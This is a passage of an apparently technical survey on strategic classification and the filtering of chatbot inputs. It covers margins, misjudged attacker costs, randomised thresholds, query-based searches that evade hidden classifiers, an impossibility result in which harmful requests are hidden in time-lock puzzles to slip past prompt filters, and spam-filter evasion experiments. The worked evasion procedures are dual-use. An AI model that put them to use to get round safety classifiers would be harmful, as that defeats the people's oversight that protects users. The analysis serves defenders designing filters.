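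The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues describe an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants and careful non-native speakers both make more errors, but a stricter threshold hurts the non-native speakers more. In 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In a simple model where each extra point takes the same effort to gain, the difference in burden between the two groups grew as the lender raised the threshold. A similar gap appears when two groups have identical scores but one finds them harder to change.

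Biologists would be at a disadvantage with a chatbot that screens for biological weapons. If their harmless messages had a mean score of 1 instead of 0, a threshold of 2 would block 15.9% of them, and the margin of 1 would raise that to 50%. This is one argument for giving verified researchers a looser threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in some form.

Milli and colleagues also suggest introducing a margin gradually, because people rarely understand a new classifier at first and get better at gaming it as they share what they learn. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An institution that starts lenient and tightens over time spares honest users from strictness that would prevent little gaming early on. That makes sense for book recommendations, but a defender who fears that even one successful attack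 would be catastrophic can't wait for attackers to improve before tightening.

### When the assumed cost is wrong

In the table, misjudging the attackers by one unit raised misses from 2.3% to 15.9%. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that such a mistake can raise errors far more. For any two cost functions that scale the features differently, even slightly, there is some population of users for which each cost function has a linear classifier that makes no errors. But on that population, a classifier that is perfect under one cost function does no better under the other than blocking everyone or passing everyone.

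The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The classifier is linear, and the defender commits to it without seeing how people respond.
- The cost of a change depends on its size, which a norm measures after scaling the features.
- Everyone, honest or not, knows the classifier and makes the cheapest change that gets them through, provided it costs less than passing is worth.
- The proof chooses the population after the two cost functions, so as to do the most damage.

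Suppose, for example, that every harmless user has a score of −0.01 and every harmful user a score of 0.01, and the defender believes that users can lower their scores by at most 1. Harmless users could then get down to −1.01 and harmful ones only to −0.99, so blocking every score above −1 would separate them perfectly. But if users can really lower their scores by only 0.97, harmless users get no lower than −0.98, and the classifier blocks everybody. If the defender instead believes the limit is 0.97, the threshold is set at −0.97, and everybody gets through if the limit is really 1. When half the users are harmless, either mistake leaves the classifier right half the time, no better than chance.

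Even with many features, the defender cannot escape by weighting them differently. The proof ensures this by spreading each group over an entire plane, with the two planes parallel and very close together. Only a classifier that measures the distance between the planes can separate the groups, so the defender can adjust only the threshold.

The example works only if harmless and harmful users start out almost indistinguishable, and the smaller the error in the assumed cost, the closer together they have to be. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but it doesn't imply that every small error is disastrous. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also give an exact formula for two groups of equal size with normally distributed features. If the groups' average scores are 4 apart, as in the table, and everyone adapts, misjudging the change in score by 1 adds 5.7 percentage points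 to the overall error rate, while misjudging it by 0.1 adds only 0.05 points.

Defenders should worry more that a small error in estimating cost can cause a large error in predicting how far an attacker can move a feature. That distance is the budget divided by the cost per unit. If a unit change costs 0.01 and the defender thinks it costs 0.02, the attacker can move the feature twice as far as expected. The same error of 0.01 on a feature that costs 5 per unit makes almost no difference. Defenders therefore need the most precise estimates for the changes that cost least. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give examples with normally distributed features in which the added error rises towards 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

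Caution doesn't necessarily help in their model. A defender who deliberately overestimates how far people can move will set a threshold that honest users can't reach, as happened with the threshold of −1. But this depends on honest users adapting, and most harmless chatbot users probably don't change their messages. If none of them adapt, no classifier can separate the two groups in the construction, and the theorem doesn't apply. In that case, a stricter threshold never lets more attacks through, and the defender can measure its false positives on ordinary traffic in advance. Overestimating the attacker still blocks harmless messages and underestimating the attacker lets harmful ones through, as in the table, but neither mistake causes a sudden jump in errors.

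The experimental results are also less alarming than the theorem. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly right and attackers who gamed the filter either more or less than predicted. It still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, repeatedly retrain a classifier instead of setting a fixed margin. In each round they compute how each malicious example would best evade the classifier, add these disguised versions to the training data and train again. The process usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds, and they report that the method held up when the assumed cost function was wrong. Both groups simulated their attackers, so a real attacker's costs could differ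 from the assumed ones by more than they tested.

### Planning for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that a defender who is unsure of the cost should write down a set of plausible ones and choose the classifier with the best worst case:

minimise over w: the largest error of w under any cost in the set

The set might, for example, allow the cost of changing a certain feature to be anywhere between 1 and 3 per unit. With many features, there are too many combinations of costs to check. But for a given classifier, the costs affect the outcome only through the largest change in score that people can achieve within their budget, which depends on a single number, the dual norm. An algorithm can therefore search the values of the dual norm that the set allows for the one that does the most damage, adjust the classifier's weights to reduce that damage, and repeat. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld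 proved that this procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-case value of a substitute for the error rate that is easier to minimise.

The substitute function isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor classifier. The usual fix is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A penalty on the ordinary l2 norm would have to be very strong to work whenever some feature is easy to change. A penalty on the dual norm can be much weaker, and one strength works for every cost function in the set. The function is non-convex only because honest users adapt. If only attackers adapt, it is already convex, and the worst cost function in the set is the one that gives the largest dual norm.

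The more basic reason for a defender to use dual-norm regularisation is that the margin is G × ‖w‖*, so penalising the dual norm penalises the margin. The penalty pushes the classifier to rely less on features that attackers can change easily. Under l1 costs, it favours spreading the weight more evenly. If the new weights separate harmless from harmful messages about as well as the old ones, the defender gets the same protection with fewer false positives. Halving every weight would achieve nothing, because it would halve the distance between harmless and harmful scores along with the margin.

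A defender who plans for the worst case has to block more harmless messages as the set grows. In the table, a defender who believes that attackers can lower their scores by anything from 1 to 2, and who wants to keep misses to at most 2.3% across that range, needs a threshold of 0 and blocks half of all harmless messages. The guarantee holds only if the true cost is in the set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suspect that performance would decline gradually if the true cost lay just outside it, but they leave the question open.

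### Attackers who aim badly

These results all assume that people respond perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that this assumption describes behaviour poorly and leads to bad decisions. If people responded perfectly, their scores would pile up exactly at the threshold and none would fall just on the rejected side, because anyone that close would find it worthwhile to cross.

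Real data mostly don't show the bunching just above a cut-off that perfect responses would produce. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off for their best loans, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so restaurants just below a rounding point have a reason to post fake reviews, but ratings don't bunch above those points. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did bunch just above the pass marks until about 2012, because the teachers who graded the exams were raising some pupils' scores to a pass. The bunching disappeared after a reform of grading largely ended this practice. Perfect responses seem to require the knowledge and control that those teachers had.

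In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid people if an app guessed from their behaviour that they had a high income. Participants who could see the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while those who couldn't see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

Someone attacking a chatbot's classifier has even less control, because they can't see the score and may not know which words raise it. But none of these examples involves determined attackers, and a skilled team with time to practise may resemble the New York teachers more than the participants in Kenya.

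The assumption also causes trouble for defenders who retrain. Suppose most people respond perfectly but a few never adapt. Just beyond a strict threshold, the defender finds only people who don't adapt, and most of them are harmless. Retraining on this data loosens the threshold, the others exploit the looser threshold, and the next round of retraining tightens it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with one feature, a stable threshold exists when everyone responds perfectly, but not when any fraction of people, however small, doesn't adapt.

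Jagadeesan and colleagues also compare all models in which nobody spends more on a change than success is worth and nobody does worse when the classifier becomes more lenient. Among these, the assumption of perfect responses leads an accuracy-maximising defender to the strictest threshold and the highest social burden. They consider this a reason to drop the assumption, since a decision-maker with several plausible models shouldn't pick the one that hurts people most. That seems right for a lender, but for a screen against biological weapons the result is a reason to keep the assumption, because a margin that stops a perfect attacker also stops a clumsy one with the same budget and costs.

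The alternative noisy response model assumes that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the classifier. Some people stop short of the threshold and remain blocked, while others go further than they need to, so people no longer cluster exactly at the threshold. Stable thresholds then exist again, even if some people never adapt. In simulations with 100,000 people, the best threshold became more lenient and the social burden fell as the noise increased.

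Misjudging the threshold can make attackers much less successful. In the earlier example, attackers who could lower their scores by 1 evaded a threshold of 2 in 15.9% of cases. If each attacker misjudged the threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would succeed in about 5.6% of cases. A defender who knew this could use a smaller margin and block fewer harmless messages.

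Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating the noise by asking a sample of people how they think the classifier works. Borrowers might answer such a survey, but attackers won't, so a chatbot's defender would have to use hired testers. The 5.6% figure also assumes that each attacker responds only once. An attacker who stops short and gets blocked learns from that and can go further next time. Noise is therefore a good reason to relax the margin only against people who don't keep trying.

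### Randomised thresholds

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can safely aim just on the permitted side of it. The defender can prevent this by making the decision partly random. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau study a game in which the defender may use any classifier but doesn't know which of several types of attacker they face, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance. They found that the game has an equilibrium only if both sides randomise.

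The defender's best strategy is to block each input just often enough to make it unattractive. Let V be what an input is worth to the attacker if it passes, L the attacker's loss if the classifier blocks it, and p the probability of a block. The attacker's expected gain is (1 − p)V − pL. To keep this at or below a cap K, the defender needs

p = (V − K) / (V + L)

or zero if V is smaller than K. With a cap of 1 and a loss of 5, the defender blocks an input worth 10 to the attacker 60% of the time and an input worth 2 only 14% of the time. Inputs worth 1 or less always pass. Blocking any less would let the attacker exceed the cap, and blocking any more would add false alarms for no benefit. A higher cap means fewer false alarms and larger gains for attackers, and the defender chooses the balance. With several types of attacker, whose gains may differ, the defender calculates p for each type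 and uses the highest.

A fixed margin blocks every harmless message within the attacker's reach, including those of little use to an attacker. The randomised rule lets most of these through. It can also account for penalties that vary between attacks, whereas Dritsoula et al., whose model it extends, assumed the same penalty for every detected attack.

The rule works less well if attackers can retry. An input that the classifier blocks 60% of the time has a 92% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A defender could make one random draw per account, so that resending the same message gives the same result, but an attacker with several accounts would still get several draws. The rule also requires that attackers actually lose L when caught. If they lose nothing, the defender in the example must block the input worth 10 to the attacker 90% of the time instead of 60%.

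Randomising also helps little when success is worth a lot to the attacker. With the same cap and loss, the defender must block an input worth 1,000 to the attacker 99.4% of the time. For harmless users, this is almost the same as a fixed rule that always blocks it.

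## Theory: searching a hidden classifier, and the limits of filtering

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's weights has to learn about it by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. If finding an evasion that is easy to carry out takes a huge number of test messages, hiding the classifier protects the defender even when such an evasion exists. For simple classifiers, the number is low enough that secrecy adds little protection against an attacker who can test freely.

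Lowd and Meek give their attacker one message that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. The attacker knows the features and the cost function, and can test any combination of feature values. The attacker tries to find a message that passes at a cost within a fixed factor of the minimal adversarial cost. A search is efficient if the number of queries is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two messages.

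No efficient search works against some classifiers. Suppose that all features are yes-or-no, that the classifier passes exactly two messages, and that the attacker knows one of them but would prefer the other. The classifier blocks every other message the attacker tests, which gives no hint of where the preferred one is, so the attacker can only guess. With 30 features, there are about a billion possibilities. But this classifier would also block almost every harmless message. A linear classifier is far more useful, and its regular shape makes it much easier to search.

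### Measuring hidden weights

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade any linear classifier with continuous features at a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero, using polynomially many queries. The result holds for the weighted l1 costs described earlier.

The weights are again (3, 1, 0.5), the threshold is 2.5, and the ideal message is (1, 1, 1). The message scores 4.5, so the gap is 2. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but does know that (0, 0, 0) gets through.

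1. The attacker starts from the ideal message and switches one feature at a time to its value in the passed message until the verdict changes. Here (0, 1, 1) already passes, so the first feature must have a positive weight.
2. By repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1 for that feature, the attacker finds that the verdict changes at about (0.33, 1, 1). This message lies on the threshold.
3. Raising the first feature by 1 from there puts the score above the threshold by exactly the first weight. The attacker now lowers the second feature until the message passes, which takes 3 units. From the same starting point, the third feature takes 6 units. The second weight is therefore a third of the first, and the third weight is a sixth of it.

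The attacker never learns that the first weight is 3 but needs only the ratios between the weights, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict. By the one-feature result, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The attacker runs one more search along that feature, starting from the ideal message, to find the point where the message gets through. If all features cost the same to change, the attacker lowers the first by 0.67, just as an attacker with full knowledge would.

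The method is efficient because it measures each feature separately, so its query count grows with the number of features, not the number of their combinations. High precision also takes few queries, since each extra query in a halving search cuts the remaining uncertainty in half. A feature with a tiny weight could take a long time to measure, but the attacker can skip any feature whose weight is too small, relative to its cost, to be the best one.

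### Yes-or-no features

An attacker can't use binary search on a feature that is either present or absent, such as a word. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even finding out whether a given one ever affects the classifier's verdict is NP-hard.

Suppose the weights are (3, 5, 9, 0.5). If the threshold is 8, the fourth feature matters, because a message with only the first two features scores exactly 8 and passes, while adding the fourth raises the score to 8.5 and the classifier blocks it. If the threshold is 10, the fourth feature never matters, because no combination of the other three scores between 9.5 and 10. Deciding whether the feature matters therefore requires finding out whether any combination of the large weights scores at or just below the threshold. Three large weights have 8 combinations, but 300 have more than 10⁹⁰.

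This difficulty does not come from secrecy, since someone who could read every weight would face the same problem. It also protects the defender less than it seems to, because the attacker has no use for features that never change a verdict and can probably do without those that matter only in a few rare combinations.

Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, an attacker can disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries. The attacker starts with the message known to pass and lists its differences from the ideal message. The attacker then tries undoing each difference and replacing any two differences with a single new one, keeping each edit that still gets through. Each successful edit reduces the number of differences by one. The search stops when no further edit works.

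Suppose the ideal message has four words with weights (6, 3, 2, 2) and the gap is 6. The attacker knows that removing the last three words, which lowers the score by 7, gets the message through. Putting back any one of them would get the message blocked. But the attacker can remove the first word and put back the last two, and then put back the second word as well. The search ends with only the first word removed, and one removal is the minimum.

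The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose the best disguise has m changes. Together they close the gap, so the most effective one closes at least 1/m of it. Suppose also that the attacker's search has stopped at a disguise with more than 2m changes. Since undoing any of those would get the message blocked, any 2m of them fall short of closing the gap. Divide these 2m changes into m pairs, and at least one pair must close less than 1/m of the gap. The most effective change in the best disguise could replace that pair, so the search can't have stopped. (If the two disguises have some changes in common, the same reasoning applies to the rest.)

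The search can still miss the minimum. Suppose the score must fall by 10 to evade the classifier, two words have a weight of 5 each, and three others have a weight of 3.4 each. Removing the two heavy words is enough. An attacker who starts by removing the three lighter ones gets stuck, because restoring any one of them leaves a drop of only 6.8, and restoring two while removing a heavy word leaves a drop of only 8.4. The attacker then removes three words instead of two. Lowd and Meek's worst result in their spam experiment was also 50% above the minimum.

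The factor of 2 depends on every change having the same cost. If costs differ, replacing two changes with one may raise the total cost of the disguise, and the argument no longer works.

### Finding an evasion without learning the classifier

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features first measures the classifier and then computes the evasion. Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker can skip the first step. When the attacker has l1 costs, their method works against any classifier whose blocked region is convex, including linear classifiers.

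The attacker picks a cost C and tests every message that raises or lowers a single feature by enough to cost exactly C. With D features, that takes at most 2D queries. If the classifier blocks all of these messages, convexity implies that it blocks everything that costs C or less, so the minimum evasion cost must be higher. If one gets through, it is an evasion of cost C, so the minimum is at most C. The attacker then repeats the test with a different C.

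The number of rounds depends on how wide the range of possible costs is at the start and how close to the minimum the attacker wants to get:

L = log₂ [ log₂(highest cost / lowest cost) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up

If the highest possible cost is 1,000 times the lowest and the attacker wants to be within 10% of the minimum, L is log₂(log₂(1,000) / log₂(1.1)) = log₂(9.97 / 0.1375) = log₂(72.5) = 6.2, rounded up to 7. In each round, the attacker tests the geometric mean of the two limits, which replaces the ratio between them with its square root. The ratio falls from 1,000 to 31.6, 5.6, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06. A starting ratio of 1,000,000 would add only one round.

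Seven rounds of 2D tests come to at most 14D queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version that needs on the order of L + D√L queries. It searches a few steps along one feature before testing the others, and drops features that can no longer give the cheapest evasion. Its exact guarantee is

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

where ⌈√L⌉ is √L rounded up. For L = 7 this is 7 + 14D, slightly worse than the plain search. At 1% accuracy L rises to 10, and the refined version needs at most 10 + 18D queries against 20D. So the improvement matters in theory but hardly at all for an attacker who would be happy with 10%. Against a linear classifier, the attacker can save more by using the message known to pass, which shows in which direction to change each feature. That cuts the plain search to 7D.

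No method can guarantee success with fewer than max(D, L) queries. Each answer is a single yes or no, so narrowing the range takes at least L answers. With fewer than D queries, at least one direction remains unexplored, and the classifier might pass a message there that the attacker would much prefer. For 1,000 features and L = 7, a search that works in every case therefore needs between 1,000 and 14,000 queries, though a lucky or well-informed attacker may need far fewer.

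These searches succeed without revealing most of the classifier. The number of queries needed to learn a convex region accurately can grow exponentially with the number of features. An attacker needs only one message whose cost is close to the lowest possible under every classifier consistent with the answers so far, and those classifiers can differ on almost everything else. A classifier can therefore be hard to copy and still be vulnerable to evasion.

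### Where searching gets expensive

If the permitted region is convex instead of the blocked one, as when a system blocks whatever either of two linear classifiers flags, testing one feature at a time can miss the lowest-cost evasion. Nelson and colleagues instead sample permitted messages at random, estimate the region's centre from them, cut away the part that can't contain a lower-cost evasion, and repeat. Each cut removes at least about a third of the volume. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of D cuts, D samples per cut and D³ queries per sample, or D⁵ queries in total.

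For 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵ queries, which would take more than 30,000 years at a thousand queries a second. So a polynomial number of queries can still be far more than any attacker could make. But D⁵ is the guarantee for one particular method, and nobody has shown that a better method is impossible. An attacker who knew that the system consisted of two linear classifiers could exploit that directly.

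With l2 costs and a convex blocked region, Nelson and colleagues proved that the search can be hard for every method. Under l1, the messages of a given cost form a diamond-like shape, and testing its 2D corners settles the verdict on everything inside. Under l2 they form a sphere, which has no corners. However many points on the sphere the attacker tests, the classifier could pass a message in a gap between them, and the number of tests needed to rule this out grows exponentially. In the worst case, the attacker needs at least

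[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum can take about 2 × 10³⁷ queries. Getting within a factor of 2 can take 1.3 million, but for a factor of 3 this bound is only about 320. If the attacker accepts a cost slightly more than ten times the minimum, testing the 200 corners works again.

The worst case doesn't include linear classifiers. Once an attacker has measured the weights, the dual-norm calculation gives the smallest change that evades the classifier under l2 as easily as under l1.

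Real attackers only need a cost below their budget, so the further the minimum lies below that budget, the less they have to search. If the budget is ten times the minimum and the starting range is 1,000 to 1, two rounds of the l1 search are enough, which takes 4D queries instead of 14D. Hiding the classifier therefore adds less protection the further the margin falls short of the attacker's budget.

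### Which assumptions chatbots break

None of these query counts is guaranteed to hold for a chatbot's classifier, because neural networks usually have neither kind of convexity. The counts also depend on four assumptions about the attacker's situation.

An attacker who tests one feature at a time must know the features and be able to set each of them separately. Lowd and Meek call this an idealisation. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query has to be a legitimate object such as an email, so the attacker has to find a text that produces the desired feature values, which is generally difficult. A chatbot's classifier computes its features from the whole wording of a message, and changing one word may shift thousands of them. This makes a systematic search harder, possibly too hard for anyone to carry out. But people don't have to search systematically, because they know what a message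 means and can guess which wording will sound harmless. Lowd and Meek note that such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries even in spam filtering, so a person might succeed in ten tries even if a systematic search would take thousands of queries.

The theorems also treat queries as free and unlimited. If each query costs q, including the risk of losing the account, an attacker who uses N queries pays

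total cost = cost of the changes + q × N

For an attack worth $500 and a search of 14,000 queries, any q above 3.6 cents uses up the entire gain. The search is also easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues mention in a footnote that starting every test from the ideal message makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), which compares attacks on machine learning with attacks on digital watermarks, proposes as one defence that a cloud service monitor incoming queries for patterns that suggest evasion. All of this raises the attacker's cost. Spreading the search over many accounts can recover some of the loss, but the attacker has to pay for the accounts.

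When a classifier changes during the search, its earlier answers become less reliable. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists frequent retraining among the ways to react to new attacks. Lowd and Meek ask whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today will be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues leave open whether efficient evasion is possible against a classifier that adapts while the attacker queries it. Retraining should usually make more work for the attacker, who has to redo at least part of the search. But in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, retraining could loosen a strict threshold, which would benefit an attacker who resends a blocked message after each update.

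Finally, each query has to return a clear yes or no. Suppose 20% of the verdicts an attacker sees are wrong, independently of each other. Sending each query nine times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate to about 2%, but a search of 14D queries then takes 126D. Repetition doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake every time. Chatbots can also hide which component produced a result. In OpenAI's two-stage design, an attacker who receives an answer can't tell whether the first stage flagged the message.

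Unclear verdicts usually make searching harder, though a randomised threshold may let the attacker get through by resending the same message. If replies also revealed the classifier's score, an attacker could see whether each change helped even when the verdict stayed the same, and would need far fewer queries.

Most of these departures make a systematic search harder than the theorems imply. A defender still can't add the published query counts to the estimated effort of an attack, because the attackers most likely to succeed don't search systematically.

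### Models that no fast filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that for some language models no sufficiently fast input classifier can work, however well its designers train it. They call such classifiers prompt filters. By contrast, a better classifier might stop the easy evasions discussed so far.

Their result rests on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. Creating such a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a long computation whose length the creator chooses. The steps have to happen one after another, so using many processors doesn't speed it up. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have studied the problem behind the original proposal for decades and believe it is hard.

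In outline, the theorem is as follows. Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. Then there are a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent one, such that

- the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful outputs, and
- if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

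The attack depends entirely on the model being able to do more computation than the filter. The attacker hides the harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. To the filter, the puzzle looks like ordinary random variation in people's wording.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because it affects both kinds of prompt equally. A filter that blocks 0.05% of the innocent prompts also blocks about 0.05% of the adversarial ones, and to stop half of the attacks it would have to block about half of the innocent prompts. A safety margin would therefore block more innocent prompts without making the filter any better at singling out attacks. The attack takes almost no effort because it requires no search, and the formal version of the theorem guarantees that the model responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as an unprotected model would respond to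 the original request.

The formal version also guarantees that the model behaves like an ordinary one on nearly all innocent prompts, so testing it with normal traffic would almost never reveal the problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that such models exist, and the model in the proof is built to solve the puzzles and act on their contents. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may look contrived, but argue that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample matters. They add that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

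Their reply is convincing for a regulator or customer who has to screen a model that somebody else built. It is less convincing for a developer like Anthropic or OpenAI, which trains both the model and the classifier and has no reason to build the model in the proof. A developer could still accidentally build a model that shares some of that model's properties, since more capable models can do longer computations on a user's input. It would take experiments to find out whether any existing model comes close enough for the theorem to matter.

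In the theorem, a filter is "significantly faster" than the model if it takes far fewer than tᶜ steps, where t is the time parameter that sets how long the model needs for the puzzle and c is an unspecified exponent between 0 and 1. If t were 10¹² and c were 0.5, the limit would be a million steps, or one millionth of t. If c were 0.9, it would be about 6% of t. The theorem describes how running times grow and gives no figures for any real system, but a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing could well fall outside it.

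Developers do run classifiers much smaller than the models they protect. In the revised version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with about 12 billion parameters, and describe models like GPT-5 as significantly larger. Large filters add delay and expense, but a developer that fears a catastrophe may accept the expense, as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier.

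#### Filters as strong as the model

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much time as the model, because that filter could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter makes sense. They argue that if it is as capable as the model and its owner trusts it, it could replace the model, and if nobody has reason to trust it, it would need a filter of its own. Both arguments assume that the two systems do the same job. A classifier only has to give a verdict on each message, and its developer can train it for that purpose alone, so it may be much easier to trust than a model that has to answer every kind of question.

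Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. Both theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. Either the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it and a private key that only it holds. The filter lacks the secret or private key and can't make up for that with any realistic amount of computing. The cryptographic assumptions are weaker than those for time-lock puzzles. This is a serious concern for anyone who deploys a model that a hostile party may have tampered with, but a chatbot provider's attackers are usually customers who have no secret arrangement with the model.

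#### Access to the inside of the model

All of these results concern filters that work without access to the model's internals, whereas a linear probe reads the model's activations. If the model has to unlock a harmful request before acting on it, some trace of the request may appear in those activations. The theorem leaves open whether a probe could detect it. Ball and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for regulation, arguing that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.

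A reviewer who reads a conversation after it ends has more time than a filter that must respond while the user waits. A time-lock puzzle only delays the solver, so a reviewer with enough computing could eventually read the request. That would be too late to withhold the answer, but the provider could still close the account. In the versions that use secret keys, extra time would not let the reviewer read the request.

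#### Checking outputs

Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about output filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer. For a given model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

The measure of harm is part of the construction, and evaluating it may take far more computing power than either the model or the filter has. It represents consequences that become clear only in the long term. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in an output.

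Much of what chatbot providers want to block is closer to the easy case, because instructions that a novice can follow must be readable, and a classifier can read them too. Judging them may still be hard in biology, where the same protocol can serve a vaccine or a weapon, but that difficulty comes from the subject, not from cryptography. The theorem on prompt filters is therefore a good argument for also checking outputs, and the theorem on output filters does little to weaken that argument for such requests.

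#### Rewriting prompts and restricting them

A filter could also rewrite each prompt before passing it on, to destroy anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues proved that this fails whenever a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive the same kinds of edits, because whatever preserves the mark can also preserve a hidden request. No known watermark survives all edits, so the result does not rule out filters that rewrite prompts heavily, but heavy rewriting may also change the meaning of harmless prompts.

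The theorem requires innocent prompts to be varied, so a service might also avoid the result by having users choose from a short menu of questions. The prompts then have no randomness in which to hide anything, and a filter can check each one against the list. The theorem applies to chatbots because people can type whatever they like.

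## Experiments on spam, fraud and malware filters

Researchers have mostly tested attacker cost models on spam, fraud and malware filters, where the attacker's goal is fairly clear. The filters in these experiments are simple by today's standards, so the results are mainly useful as a history of the method. They show how much a predicted cost depends on which of the attacker's changes the cost model counts and how heavily it weights each one.

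### Disguising spam word by word

Lowd and Meek tested their search methods on the two Hotmail spam filters mentioned earlier, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. Recipients had labelled the 500,000 training messages, and both filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. Each filter's threshold was strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek thought this figure was somewhat inflated because volunteers label their mail inconsistently, but it is 200 times the rate that Anthropic reports for its newer chatbot classifiers. The same filters would have been easier to evade with a threshold that users would tolerate.

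The simulated spammer sends messages to a test account behind the filter and sees which ones get through. The attacker's cost is the number of words added or disguised. Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer could not guess most of the 290,000 features, so they let the spammer use only ordinary English words. They tried three word lists and ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message.

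| Word list | Filter | Words changed, median | Words changed, worst run | Queries, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 23,000 |
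| 1,000 random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 9,000 |

The typical disguise was short and usually within 17% of the minimum. Finding it took far more work than making the changes, but the cost function counted only the changes. Against naive Bayes, a spammer with the full dictionary changed 11 fewer words than one with the common words, but needed 236,000 more queries. The extra queries are worthwhile only if changing one more word is worse for the spammer than sending about 21,000 test messages. Most spammers would surely accept the longer disguise, so the attack that minimizes the cost function isn't the one a sensible attacker would choose.

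The maximum entropy filter had more large weights, so fewer changes were enough to get a message past it. The search therefore had fewer changes to test for removal or replacement, which helps explain why evading this filter took less than half as many queries.

The table leaves out the runs that failed at the start. The search begins by swapping words between the spam message and the legitimate one until the filter's classification changes. It never changed in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because the spammer could alter only the body of the message at this stage and other features sometimes outweighed everything in it. Large weights may have helped the defender, since a few heavily weighted features outside the body can determine the classification. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to overcome this problem, at worst by starting from a different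 pair of messages, so the failures reflect the rules of the simulation more than the strength of the filters.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the disguised messages would still work as advertisements. Changing 723 words could leave little of the advertisement, or could just mean adding harmless words below it that no reader will notice, and both count as 723 changes.

### Swapping a word for its equivalent

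Counting every changed word overstates the attacker's cost when another word would do the same job, as the swap of "cheap" for "inexpensive" showed. Li and Vorobeychik named this kind of swap feature cross-substitution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. A spammer can also misspell a word slightly so that people can still read it. Malware filters are also vulnerable to substitution. Unix operating systems have several commands that display a file, so a detector that learns to associate only one of them with malicious scripts is easy to evade.

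Their cost function gives each feature i a set Fᵢ, which contains the feature itself and its acceptable substitutes:

c(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × min |xⱼ − xᵢᵃ|, taking the minimum over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker changed

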